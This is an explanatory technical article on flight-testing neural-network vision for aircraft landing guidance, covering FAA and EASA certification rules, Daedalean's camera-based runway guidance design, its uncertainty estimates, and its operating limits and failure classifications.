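# Flight-test campaigns for machine-learning vision in landing, taxiing and traffic detection

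## Why learned vision is flown before it is certified

Learned vision is software that extracts information from camera images with a neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Since about 2018, aircraft makers and avionics firms have flown such software on aircraft ranging from a light Cessna to an Airbus test airliner to find runways, follow taxiways or spot other aircraft. None of these systems was certified at the time, but the flights were legal. The firms needed them to collect training images and evidence, and regulators had no settled way to approve a trained network on the ground.

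### The three tasks and what does them now

Landing guidance tells a pilot or an autopilot the aircraft's distance from the runway, its height and how far it is to one side. In visual meteorological conditions (VMC), when the weather is clear enough to fly and avoid traffic by eye, pilots judge these by looking. In cloud they use satellite navigation or the instrument landing system (ILS), radio equipment on the ground that shows an aircraft its deviation from the approach path. An ILS helps only at runways equipped with one. Satellite signals reach nearly everywhere, but they suffer outages, and an attacker can jam or fake them. Satellite guidance also requires precise coordinates for the runway. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) give these weaknesses as a reason for trying a camera, which needs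 no equipment outside the aircraft and so can still work when satellite guidance fails. They wrote the paper for the Swiss company Daedalean as part of a joint project with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

Balduzzi and colleagues base their safety argument on accident figures. Landing accounts for 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes, and more than 90% of accidents happen in visual meteorological conditions, when the pilot could see the runway. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because light aircraft do most of their flying in good weather and would have most of their accidents then anyway. The paper also overstates the case in saying that general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) has no instruments to assist in landing, since many light aircraft carry instrument landing system (ILS) receivers.

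Airbus has a different motive. An aircraft that is to land itself almost anywhere cannot rely on every airport having navigation equipment, according to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* by Acubed, Airbus's Silicon Valley unit. Acubed was working with ATTOL, Airbus's project for automatic taxi, take-off and landing.

Taxi guidance is the same problem on the ground. Pilots follow painted centrelines, read the signs beside the taxiway and obey the controller. A moving map with a satellite position helps, but pilots still rely mainly on sight. The most feared mistake is rolling onto an active runway without clearance.

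Traffic detection means noticing other aircraft early enough to avoid them. Pilots do this by looking out of the window and with help from transponders, radios that reply to radar and nearby collision-avoidance equipment with an aircraft's identity and altitude. Some gliders and old light aircraft have no working transponder, and the pilot's eyes are often the only protection against colliding with them.

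### How regulators approve an aircraft function

Regulators approve a function on a particular kind of aircraft, not a network by itself, and they start with the consequences of failure. They class each way a system can fail, called a failure condition, by its effect. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), guidance for small aeroplanes, has four classes above "no safety effect". A minor failure condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one does either to a significant degree. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the crew so much that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks properly, or seriously injures or kills an occupant. A catastrophic one kills several people, or kills or incapacitates a pilot, normally with the loss of the aeroplane.

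The worse a failure's effect, the rarer it has to be, and the FAA sets numerical targets. For the lightest aircraft, it started from accident rates. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had roughly one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, and the aircraft's own systems accounted for about a tenth of those, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that such an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gave a target of one per million hours for each. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the airliner figure by the same arithmetic, dividing one accident per ten million hours among an assumed hundred failure conditions to get one per billion hours for each. Because ten and a hundred are round guesses, the targets are best read as orders of magnitude.

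Airliners thus face a target for catastrophic failures a thousand times stricter than light aircraft do. The gap was partly a policy choice, since the FAA wrote in an earlier version of its small-aircraft guidance that it wanted to make new safety equipment easier to introduce. The less strict target makes light aircraft an attractive place to start with learned vision. For airliners, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* adds the condition that no single failure may be catastrophic, and failures count as one unless they can be shown to be independent. That would be hard to show for two copies of the same network, because a scene that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

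Flight tests cannot show rates like these. The FAA warns against applying probability values to a typical certification flight test because the sample is too small. Engineers can estimate how often parts that wear out will fail from known failure rates, but software does not wear out, and its faults are development mistakes present from the first flight. Regulators therefore ask for a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously a function must be developed, from A, the most rigorous, to E, where a failure has no safety effect. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the usual scale, with level A for catastrophic failure conditions, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor.

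The required DALs also differ for small aircraft. For the lightest class, the FAA's 2011 guidance calls for level C for a function's main system, even where a failure could be catastrophic. The table gives the highest allowed average probability of failure per flight hour, followed by the main system's typical DAL.

| Failure condition | Light single-engine aircraft | Commuter aircraft | Airliner |
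|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000; D | 1 in 1,000; D | 1 in 1,000; D |
| Major | 1 in 10,000; C | 1 in 100,000; C | 1 in 100,000; C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 100,000; C | 1 in 10 million; B | 1 in 10 million; B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 million; C | 1 in 1 billion; A | 1 in 1 billion; A |

The small-aircraft columns reflect classes based mainly on weight and engine type. The FAA later proposed, in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes*, to replace such divisions with ones based on performance and risk, while maintaining the same level of safety.

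A function's class depends more on what the function is allowed to do than on the technology inside it. The FAA gives the transponder, which is compulsory in much airspace, as an example of a system that may have only minor failure conditions, whereas an automatic landing system is optional but can have catastrophic ones. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, considers a network that reads airport signs. If the network only tells the pilot what a sign is, and the pilot keeps watching and steering, level D is enough. If it triggers a cockpit warning or automatic braking, it needs level C. If the aircraft taxis itself using those readings, the network needs level B or A, depending on the aircraft. A firm that begins with a cockpit display is therefore starting with the version that is easiest to certify.

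### Why a trained network fits badly with software rules

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Under it, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. They also trace from code back to requirements, to make sure that every piece of code serves a requirement.

Tracing ordinary software to its requirements is laborious but possible. If a requirement fixes how quickly an aircraft's nose must swing back after a gust, an engineer derives a number from it and writes that number into the yaw controller, where an inspector can find it. A network that finds runways may contain millions of numbers, none of them chosen to represent a runway edge. Training adjusted them together, and which ones matter depends on the image. Durand and colleagues point out that tracing such a number to a requirement would mean first tracing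 the training data to that requirement. Even then, the network's intermediate layers form representations that people cannot match to requirements.

Coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, is another problem, which Dmitriev and colleagues list alongside traceability and explainability. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplications and additions, and almost any image will exercise nearly all of it. A high score is therefore easy to get and is very little evidence that the network will find the next runway.

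The FAA distinguishes failures, where a part stops working as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in requirements and design. Probability targets were developed for failures, while development assurance is meant to catch errors. Neural networks blur this distinction. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway has not broken, so the mistake looks like a design error, but it also happens at a rate that depends on the light and the scenery, which makes it look like an unreliable part. The hazard analysis can handle this, since the FAA already asks applicants to consider hazards that arise from a system's normal response to unusual outside conditions. The difficulty comes at the next step, which is showing that the software is good enough.

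Durand and colleagues would treat the network much as engineers treat hardware. Without analyzing its internals, they would measure how often it fails across its operating limits (the distances, angles, weather, light and runway types it is meant to handle) and surround it with conventional software that bounds and monitors its output. In their illustrative hazard table, a missed runway is a major failure condition, allowed once in 10,000 approaches, while a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and allowed once in a billion. The missed runway has the looser limit partly because the network does not operate the controls directly. They acknowledge that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers a measured failure probability necessary but not sufficient. EASA and Daedalean have focused on a W-shaped development process that adds steps for data and training. Both approaches require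 large numbers of images representing real operating conditions, and simulators can supply only some of them.

### Permission to fly without a certificate

In the United States, developers can flight-test uncertified vision systems under an experimental certificate. In eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the first purpose listed for these certificates is research and development, which covers testing new design concepts, equipment, installations, operating techniques or uses of aircraft. Lancair Owners' *Blazing a New Trail in a "Special" Place* explains to private builders that the category includes aircraft that have no type certificate (the approval of a design) or no longer conform to theirs, provided they are in a condition for safe operation. An ordinary light aeroplane carrying an unapproved camera and computer can fall into this category.

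The applicant states the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and the areas it will cover. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can ask for anything else it needs to protect the public. A research certificate lasts at most three years before it must be renewed. The FAA also sets operating limitations for each purpose, and according to Shackelford Law, an aviation law firm, these are part of the certificate.

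Under the rule in the FAA's *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, operators of all experimental aircraft may fly only for the certificate's stated purpose and must stay inside an assigned area until they have shown that the aircraft is controllable. They also may not sell seats as an airline would. According to *FAR Decoded*, from the flying school Angle of Attack, the rule excludes everyone not essential to the flight. The paragraph it cites is less restrictive, but the FAA can restrict who comes aboard through the limitations it writes for an individual aircraft.

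The European Union's counterpart is the permit to fly. It covers aircraft that do not meet the airworthiness requirements, or have not yet been shown to meet them, but can fly safely under defined conditions. Development testing is one of the accepted purposes. The conditions fix the aircraft's configuration and can restrict the airspace, the crew and who else may be on board. Either EASA or a design organisation it has authorised to do so approves the conditions.

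The authority accepts that a particular aircraft, with a particular crew in a particular place, can carry out the test safely even if the new software turns out to be useless. Neither document is an assessment of the network itself. The pilot and the restrictions keep the test safe, so a good flight record under them partly reflects how well they worked.

### The usual order of tests

There is no official sequence, but most programmes pass through some version of these stages:

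1. Recording only. A camera and a disk go along while the crew fly as usual. Engineers train networks on the images and replay them on the ground. On three of the runways on its Florida test list, Daedalean had flown 31 approaches for training data before its 2021 demonstration there.
2. Running without authority. The network processes images in flight, but nobody acts on the output. Engineers compare it with satellite positions and learn whether the onboard computer keeps up. The pilot still decides where the aircraft goes, so the camera never records the views that the network's own mistakes would have led to.
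3. Advising the pilot. An advisory system shows information and cannot move the controls. A wrong answer can now do harm, though only by way of a pilot who believes it.
4. Steering under supervision. In closed-loop flight the system's output steers the aircraft while a pilot stands ready to take over. A small error in estimated position moves the aircraft, which changes the next image, and the error may then shrink or grow. No amount of replayed video reproduces this fully.
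5. Certified use. The function works in ordinary service within its operating limits, and its safety no longer depends on a test crew.

Programmes skip stages, merge them or take them in another order. The Visual Landing System (VLS), Daedalean's camera-based runway guidance prototype, recorded images, processed them and showed guidance on a cabin tablet during the same approaches in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues also analysed fully autonomous landing, but only on paper. Airbus aimed for automatic flight with ATTOL from the start. EASA's roadmap, as Durand and colleagues summarise it, runs from crew assistance in 2022–2025 through human–machine collaboration in 2025–2030 to full autonomy from 2035, but a test crew can supervise an automatic landing long before anyone is ready to approve one. Teams may also have to repeat earlier stages, because retraining a network changes its parameters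 and the previous flights tested the old version. A careful team then returns to replayed recordings and silent running before it lets a pilot rely on the new one.

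## How a camera image becomes landing guidance

Daedalean's Visual Landing System (VLS) gives a pilot much the same guidance as an ILS. Its neural networks find the runway in the image and measure its shape, and conventional software does nearly everything else. The table shows how the design that Balduzzi and colleagues describe processes one image.

| Stage | Output | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images of 3,000 by 4,096 pixels (12.3 megapixels), 6 per second | Hardware |
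| Runway detector | A box around each possible runway, with a confidence value | Learned |
| Tracker | A list of runways, followed from image to image | Conventional |
| Cropping | A picture of the selected runway, 128 by 128 pixels | Conventional |
| Runway extractor | Six numbers describing the runway's shape in the picture, with uncertainties | Learned |
| Pose converter | The aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway | Conventional; needs the runway's width |
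| Filter | Smoothed position and attitude, and deviations from the glide path | Conventional; needs the runway's slope |

Acubed prefers to find the runway with a convolutional network, which learns from examples to combine simple visual features into more complex ones. Acubed considers handwritten rules, such as looking for two long pale lines that converge, too brittle outside controlled conditions. Once the software has the runway's outline, the remaining steps are geometry and statistics, which engineers know how to write and certify.

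### Finding the runway

The detector network processes each full image separately, and the tracker links detections from one image to the next. The tracker predicts where each box should appear in the next image, allowing for the camera's movement, and matches the box to any new detection close enough to the prediction. A runway becomes available for selection only after a set number of detections, and the tracker drops it after a set number of misses.

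Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how these settings affect tracking. If the network misses a visible runway in 5% of images and the tracker requires five consecutive detections, locking on takes an average of 5.84 images, or just under a second. If the network misses the runway in 10% of images during a five-minute track, a tracker that drops the runway after five consecutive misses has a 1.6% chance of doing so at some point. Requiring ten consecutive misses reduces that chance to about one in six million.

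The second figure is far too good to rely on because the calculation treats each miss as independent. Ten images cover only 1.7 seconds, and sun glare can easily last longer than that. Balduzzi and colleagues say a complete assessment would have to include correlations between misses.

The tracker removes most random false detections because they rarely line up from image to image. But a stretch of road that looks like a runway produces false detections in a consistent place, so the tracker will follow it as steadily as a real runway.

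After the pilot selects a runway or the flight plan specifies one, the software enlarges the box around that runway to three times its original size, to include some of the surroundings, and rescales the contents to 128 by 128 pixels. The second network uses only this small image, which has 1/750 as many pixels as the camera image.

### Six numbers instead of four corners

To calculate an aircraft's three position coordinates and three attitude angles, the software needs at least six numbers from the picture. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against using the runway's four corners, although these would give eight. Trees or weather can hide a corner, and the near corners leave the picture once the aircraft passes the threshold, the near end of the runway. A small error in locating one corner also changes the angle between the runway's sidelines, and the height calculation depends heavily on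 that angle.

Their network estimates these instead:

- the two coordinates of the vanishing point, where the sidelines would meet if someone extended them (it can lie outside the picture);
- an inclination angle;
- the angle between the left and right sidelines;
- a bisector angle, for the direction of the line midway between them;
- the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold.

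Roughly, the first three numbers describe the camera's direction and tilt, and the other three describe its position. A sideline is visible along most of its length even when a tree covers its end.

Height shows how the geometry works. Take a level camera directly in line with the runway, at height h, and call the runway's width w. The angle A between the sidelines in the picture then satisfies

tan(A/2) = w / (2h).

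The formula does not include distance, because at a given height the sidelines spread at the same angle whether the runway is one kilometre away or three. An aircraft two nautical miles from a 30-metre-wide runway on a 3° approach is 194 metres up, and the angle between the sidelines is 8.8°. If the network outputs 9.8°, the formula gives 174 metres, 20 metres too low. At a height of 60 metres, the same 1° error changes the result by only about 2 metres. Balduzzi and colleagues found this pattern across the whole approach. The height estimate was sensitive to the sideline angle when the aircraft was far away and high. When the aircraft was within a kilometre of the runway and lined up with it, small errors in any of the six numbers had little effect on the estimates of height, distance or glide angle.

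The six numbers correspond to exactly one position and attitude, so the software can draw where the runway's outline should appear on the camera image. If the drawn outline lies exactly on the runway and the database is correct, the computed position must be right, however the network computed it. The pilot can check this without knowing anything about neural networks. The check is weakest at long range, where few people would notice on a cockpit display that a sideline was off by a degree.

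Nothing in the training requires the network to rely on the runway, so it could also use the horizon or lights beside the runway. To find out what it used, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred one 8-by-8-pixel patch of the image at a time and measured how far the computed position moved. On single approaches in Brno, Buochs and Florida, the patches that mattered most lay on the runway's corners and lines and along the horizon. This is mostly reassuring, but on the Buochs approach the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft got closer, even though the runway was then easiest to see.

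### Why one camera needs the runway's width

The height formula contains only the ratio of the runway's width to the aircraft's height. A runway twice as wide, seen from twice as far away and twice as high, has the same outline in the image. More training cannot remove this ambiguity unless the image contains something else of known size. The VLS therefore looks up the width in a conventional runway database, which also holds the runway's name, the coordinates of its ends and its slope.

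Suppose the database lists a runway as 30 metres wide when it is really 32. An aircraft is 2,000 metres out and 105 metres up. The software scales the whole scene by 30/32, so it computes a distance of 1,875 metres and a height of 98 metres, both about 6% too low. The glide angle is still 3.0°, because distance and height shrink by the same factor. A pilot who follows the glide path indication therefore still flies the right path. The opposite error, listing a 30-metre runway as 32 metres wide, is more dangerous because the computed height is nearly 7% too high and the aircraft is lower than the display shows.

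In the Florida tests, an inaccurate width for one runway made the distance and height estimates there too low. Monitoring the images cannot catch this kind of error, because the same image fits both the correct and the incorrect position. Comparing the result with an altimeter could, but Daedalean kept other sensors out of the position calculation so that the guidance would depend on images alone. The company suggests that a later version might estimate the width with onboard sensors.

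The difficulty largely disappears after landing, when the camera's height above the pavement is known. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system for that stage, with cameras on the nose and both wings. Its network has to supply only the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading relative to that line.

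### Estimating the uncertainty

The extractor consists of four networks. Each has about 2.25 million parameters and outputs 27 numbers for every crop. Six are the estimates, and the other 21 encode how uncertain each estimate is and how the errors are correlated.

Nobody labels the training images with an uncertainty. The networks learn it from their own errors. For one parameter, if e is the error and σ is the standard deviation that the network outputs, training tries to minimise

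log σ + e² / (2σ²).

A small σ makes the second term large when the estimate is wrong, but a large σ always increases the first term. The sum is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Over many images, the network therefore learns to output its typical error for each kind of image, which is larger when the runway is distant or blurred. The VLS uses a six-dimensional version of the same formula.

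The variance each network predicts covers uncertainty caused by the image itself, such as low resolution or haze, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. It does not cover epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned, so the system uses four networks. They share a design and a training method but start from different random parameters. They should nearly agree on familiar kinds of image but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The software averages their estimates. It calculates the combined variance by adding the variance among the four estimates to the average of the four predicted variances.

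For example, suppose the networks estimate the sideline angle as 8°, 9°, 9° and 10°, each with a standard deviation of 1°. The combined estimate is 9°, with a standard deviation of 1.2°. If the estimates were instead 5°, 8°, 10° and 13°, the combined estimate would still be 9°, but its standard deviation would be 3.1°.

The method fails when all four networks make the same mistake. This is a serious possibility because they learned from the same pictures, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would need to study how the networks' failures differ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them should fall within one standard deviation. Partway through training, on held-out images very similar to the training images, between 73% and 88% did, depending on the parameter, so the stated uncertainties were somewhat too large. On runways that Daedalean had left out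 of training, only 22% of the errors in the sideline angle and 23% of those in the vertical position of the vanishing point fell within one standard deviation, so the stated uncertainties were too small. The median error in the sideline angle was 1.7° on these runways, compared with 0.4° on the similar images. In the example of an aircraft 194 metres up, an error of 1.7° would make the height estimate wrong by 30 to 45 metres.

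A separate analysis of the four-network ensemble found that its uncertainties were too large on average, even on validation images. However, an average over mostly familiar runways can hide overconfidence on a few unfamiliar ones, where a pilot would most need a warning.

### Smoothing the result

A formula converts the averaged estimates into position and attitude, which a Kalman filter then smooths. For each new image, the filter predicts the aircraft's position from its previous position, using a simple model of a descent. It then blends the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller uncertainty. If the filter predicts a height of 150 metres with a standard deviation of 5, and the camera measurement is 160 metres with a standard deviation of 10, the blended height is 152 metres. The software then compares the smoothed position with the chosen glide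 path and outputs the vertical and horizontal deviations, each with an uncertainty.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the Kalman filter in simulation on one straight and one curved approach, both starting 3 kilometres out. The raw estimates were noisy. A two-second moving average still left some outliers on the curved approach, but the Kalman filter left no large ones.

The simulation was easier than real flight because it drew a new random error for each image. On real approaches, the network's errors persisted for about 3 seconds, or 18 images. Averaging 18 independent measurements cuts the random error to about a quarter, but averaging 18 that share most of the same error hardly helps. A filter designed for independent errors will still lower its uncertainty estimate as if the errors were independent. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest filters designed for correlated errors as one remedy. Smoothing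 would not remove a constant error, such as one caused by a wrong runway width.

### Rejecting unsuitable images

A trained network will produce six numbers for any picture, even one with no runway, such as a picture of a car park. The extractor's design includes two out-of-distribution checks, which warn when an input does not resemble the network's training data. Daedalean had not finished this part of the design and switched it off for the Florida flights.

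The conventional check uses a rough position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors to confirm that the aircraft is within the operating limits. It also measures whether the image is too dark, too bright, too blurred or too low in contrast. Relying on satellite navigation is awkward because the system is meant partly as a backup for it, and a faked position could make the check reject good images or accept bad ones.

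The other check uses the ensemble's uncertainty. The software divides each uncertainty by its average on the training images, combines the results into one score, and rejects the crop if the score is above a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.66 times the 99th percentile of the training scores and report a recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.986.

They measured precision and recall on two collections of crops: the validation images, which contain runways, and false detections from flight, which do not. Judging by how the figures change with the threshold, recall is the share of genuine runway crops that the check accepted, and precision is the share of accepted crops that contained a runway. The check wrongly rejected 3.6% of the genuine crops, and in the examples they show of these, the runway was very distant, very close or hard to see. With a looser threshold of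 1.06, the check accepted 99.1% of the genuine crops, but about one in eight accepted crops had no runway in it.

Precision depends on the ratio of genuine to false crops in the test. If there were equal numbers of each, a precision of 0.986 would mean that 1.4% of the false crops were accepted as genuine. If there were ten genuine crops for every false one, 14% of the false crops would have been accepted. Balduzzi and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest product of precision and recall on these same images, so results on new images would probably be somewhat worse.

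The larger limitation is that the test covered only one kind of unsuitable input, a crop without a runway, so it provides little evidence about snow, dusk or an unusual runway. The score also rises only if the networks' uncertainty rises, and the uncertainty they output was often too small on the runways left out of training.

### Checking whether the corners fit together

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, tried a check that does not depend on the network being uncertain when it is wrong. Their method again uses the four runway corners, which give eight coordinates, two more than the position calculation needs. The extra two make it possible to test whether the corners are consistent with each other. The six parameters of the VLS don't allow this test, because any sensible set of six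 corresponds to some position. The first author had also worked on Daedalean's report for the FAA, and Airbus's Acubed supported the research.

The network produces a coarse map for each corner, with higher values where the corner is more likely to be. Averaging the positions on the map, weighted by their values, locates the corner more finely than the map's grid. The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, which it learns in much the same way as the VLS networks do.

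The check adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which satellite receivers use to detect a faulty signal when they have more satellites in view than they need. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits the four corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures the gaps between those points and the network's estimates. It divides each gap by the stated standard deviation and sums the squares, with a correction for the fitting. If the total is large, no aircraft position fits all four corners together, and the software should reject them. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality and would reject the good cases. The method needs the real positions of all four corners, so it relies more heavily on the runway database than the VLS does.

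Valentin and colleagues used a public collection of runway images called LARD, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. Their three networks had average errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels in crops of 224 by 224 pixels. Versions with a more common output layer had errors of 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels. All the models ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. Valentin and colleagues split the images at random, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation, which makes this an easier test than Daedalean's, which used runways left out of training. They call for further studies on real-world images.

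The stated uncertainties were close to correct but slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. With two spare measurements, the total exceeds 9.2 by chance 1% of the time if the uncertainties are right, but about 4% of the time if the real errors are 20% larger than stated. Even 1% would be too many false alarms for a cockpit, since at 30 images per second it would mean one roughly every three seconds. A practical system would need a much higher threshold, or would have to wait for several failures in a row.

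To test the check, Valentin and colleagues took the network's normal outputs and moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, imitating an error the network sometimes makes. The check clearly separated the altered outputs from the normal ones. This is good evidence that it can detect large errors at one end of the runway, but they did not report the smallest error it can detect.

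The check also gets weaker when the corner errors are correlated, and it can miss the fault if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network outlined a parallel runway of the same length and width, the four corners would fit together, and the software would calculate a consistent position relative to the wrong runway.

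## Operating limits and the advisory role

Checks on a network's output always miss some errors, so developers also reduce risk without changing the network. They can restrict the system to conditions in which runways are fairly easy to find, and they can limit it to advising the pilot, so that a wrong answer does harm only if the pilot follows it. Daedalean did both with the VLS. The two measures depend on each other, because a pilot can catch a wrong answer only when conditions are good enough to see the runway.

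### The limits of the VLS

Balduzzi and colleagues wrote the limits for a light aircraft approaching a hard runway by day in VMC. They give few reasons for the limits, so the middle column of the table is partly inferred from the system's design.

| Limit | Hazard it removes | What reveals a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the threshold (about 560 to 3,700 metres) | Runways too small in the image for a good height estimate; the last seconds before landing, when there is little time to correct an error | Satellite position and the runway database |
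| Glide angle of 2.5° to 8° | Flat views in which the runway shrinks to a thin strip; unusually steep descents | Satellite position and the runway database |
| Lateral deviation under 5° | Views from far to one side, where distance estimates get worse | Satellite position and the runway database |
| Heading within 30° of the runway's, pitch under 20°, roll under 30° | Attitudes in which the runway slides out of the picture | Inertial sensors; the pilot's instruments |
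| Visibility over 4 kilometres | Haze or rain that hides the runway | The pilot's judgement; image contrast, indirectly |
| Sun more than 5° above the horizon | Glare from a low sun; dusk | Date, time and position; image brightness, indirectly |
| Hard surface with a visible centreline and runway number | Grass strips; snow over the markings | The pilot |
| Runway listed in the database | Unknown width and slope; most objects that only look like runways | The software, which finds no entry |

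The limits also exclude approaches without engine power and all of the traffic pattern except its long final leg. The system doesn't choose between parallel runways either, so a pilot or another system has to do that. Nearly every airport has taxiways and access roads that resemble runways, so the limits can't exclude them. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore require the system to tell them apart from runways.

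On a 3° approach, the aircraft is about 30 metres up when it reaches the 0.3-mile limit. At 65 knots, a light aircraft crosses the threshold 17 seconds later. The pilot flies this last stretch by eye and has those 17 seconds to correct any error left by the guidance.

An aircraft can be inside the limits and still be badly placed to land. Balduzzi and colleagues measure the lateral angle from a point two kilometres beyond the threshold, so at 0.3 nautical miles the aircraft may be more than 220 metres to one side of a runway perhaps 30 metres wide. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) chose much tighter limits for a new version of the LARD image collection, partly because the first version included unrealistic landings. They allow 3° to either side, measured from the threshold, or 29 metres at the same distance. They also reduce the permitted roll from 30° far out to 10°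 in the last 2,500 metres, while the VLS limits allow 30° all the way in.

Wide operating limits keep the guidance working for a pilot who has drifted off course and needs it most, but they require more training data. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the permitted range of positions into 1,000 boxes, and only about 700 contained any real training or validation images. The empty boxes were situations too dangerous to fly just to collect images, such as a steep approach from far to one side. Synthetic images can fill some of these gaps, but they are weaker evidence. The collection also had no desert surroundings, no runways wider than 50 metres and too little poor weather. The stated limits permit a wide runway in the desert, so a pilot could stay within them and still encounter conditions missing from the data.

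The limits are also not fully consistent. Balduzzi and colleagues want the whole runway visible in the camera image, but in 4-kilometre visibility, the worst permitted, the far end of a 1,200-metre runway is hidden until the aircraft is within 2.8 kilometres (about 1.5 nautical miles) of the near end. The useful range in those conditions is therefore shorter than the stated one.

### Noticing that the aircraft has left the limits

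In the full design, the out-of-distribution checks compare the aircraft's rough position with the operating limits. A separate function uses the position and the uncertainty of the estimates to determine whether to show guidance. The guidance stops when the aircraft leaves the limits.

Position is easier to check than visibility, because nothing on board measures visibility and the software has to estimate it from the image. Daedalean's sample requirements call for the network to work with images that have a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95 and a sharpness above 4.5, all in the software's own units. Low contrast can mean haze or grey asphalt on grey ground, and a hazy image with one sharp, dark object in it might still meet these requirements.

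The sun's angle above the horizon is easy to calculate from the date, time and position. In Florida in March, it drops below 5° roughly 25 minutes before sunset. Thick cloud can make the scene too dark for the camera much earlier, and the pilot may not notice because eyes adapt to fading light. The camera in the Florida tests had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images looked darker than the view from the cockpit.

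Bougacha and colleagues found that a runway's coordinates can differ by a few metres between sources of satellite imagery, enough to change whether an aircraft near the boundary of the operating limits counts as inside or outside them. They added an "extended" band around the main limits and labelled images in that band separately. A cockpit system faces much the same problem with its position sensors, and without some margin, its guidance could switch on and off near the boundary with each new position.

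Most of this was still planned when Daedalean flew in Florida. The out-of-distribution checks were switched off, and the monitors meant to detect a loss of function did not yet exist. Even a finished product would rely largely on the pilot to observe the weather limits. For every failure of the advisory system, Balduzzi and colleagues assume the pilot is flying in daytime VMC, as the aircraft's flight manual would require.

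### The same failure in two roles

Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed the system's failures twice, first for a display that advises a pilot and then for an aircraft that lands without human help. They offer the second analysis only as an example, because autonomous landing was outside the project's scope.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Landing the aircraft alone |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection stops, with or without a warning | Minor | Minor |
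| The detector reports something that is not a runway | Minor | Not listed |
| The detector misses a runway | Minor | Not listed |
| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring stops | Major | Catastrophic |
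| Monitoring gives false alarms | Minor | Minor |

If the guidance is wrong and no warning appears, Balduzzi and colleagues expect a pilot to notice the mistake by looking at the runway, correct the path and land by other means. They class the failure as major because this takes effort and reduces the safety margin somewhat. An autopilot cannot check the runway this way, so it follows the wrong path, possibly into the ground. The failure is then catastrophic unless an independent system compares the guidance with other sensors.

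The effect of a silent loss of guidance also depends on whether a pilot or an autopilot is flying. A pilot can see from the blank display that the guidance has gone. An autopilot stops following the approach and holds its attitude or altitude, and a higher-level system has to identify the cause before it can climb away or choose another way to land. Balduzzi and colleagues class the autopilot case as hazardous.

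If the warning works, lost or wrong guidance is a minor failure in both the advisory and autonomous roles. The monitor that gives the warning therefore needs the same rigour as the guidance it checks. Balduzzi and colleagues assign both functions DAL C in the advisory role and DAL A in the autonomous one.

Under the FAA's 2011 guidance, a light single-engine aircraft needs no more than level C, so removing the pilot does not automatically make level A necessary. Balduzzi and colleagues do not tie their levels to that guidance, and the one example they cite covers aircraft that take off vertically. For a light single-engine aircraft, the change of role would mainly lower the permitted failure rate, from one in 10,000 flight hours to one in a million.

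Classifying failures in the advisory role as major is also questionable. Balduzzi and colleagues justify it by "large reduction of safety margins", but on the FAA's scale a large reduction makes a failure hazardous, and a major failure involves only a significant reduction. They use the same phrase to justify the hazardous class in their table for autonomous operation. They may simply have chosen the wrong word. If they did mean "large", a light single-engine aircraft would still need level C, but its permitted failure rate would be ten times lower, and a commuter aircraft would need level B.

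### Why runway detection stays at level D

Runway detection stays at design assurance level (DAL) D whether the system advises a pilot or lands an autonomous aircraft, because losing detection only prevents the guidance from starting. Without a detection, a pilot lands by eye, as pilots do now, and an autonomous aircraft uses another landing method, which Balduzzi and colleagues assume it has.

That assumption is weaker when an autonomous aircraft is using the VLS as a backup for satellite navigation. The aircraft has by then lost one landing method, and the airport may have no ILS. If no third method exists, losing runway detection is much worse than minor.

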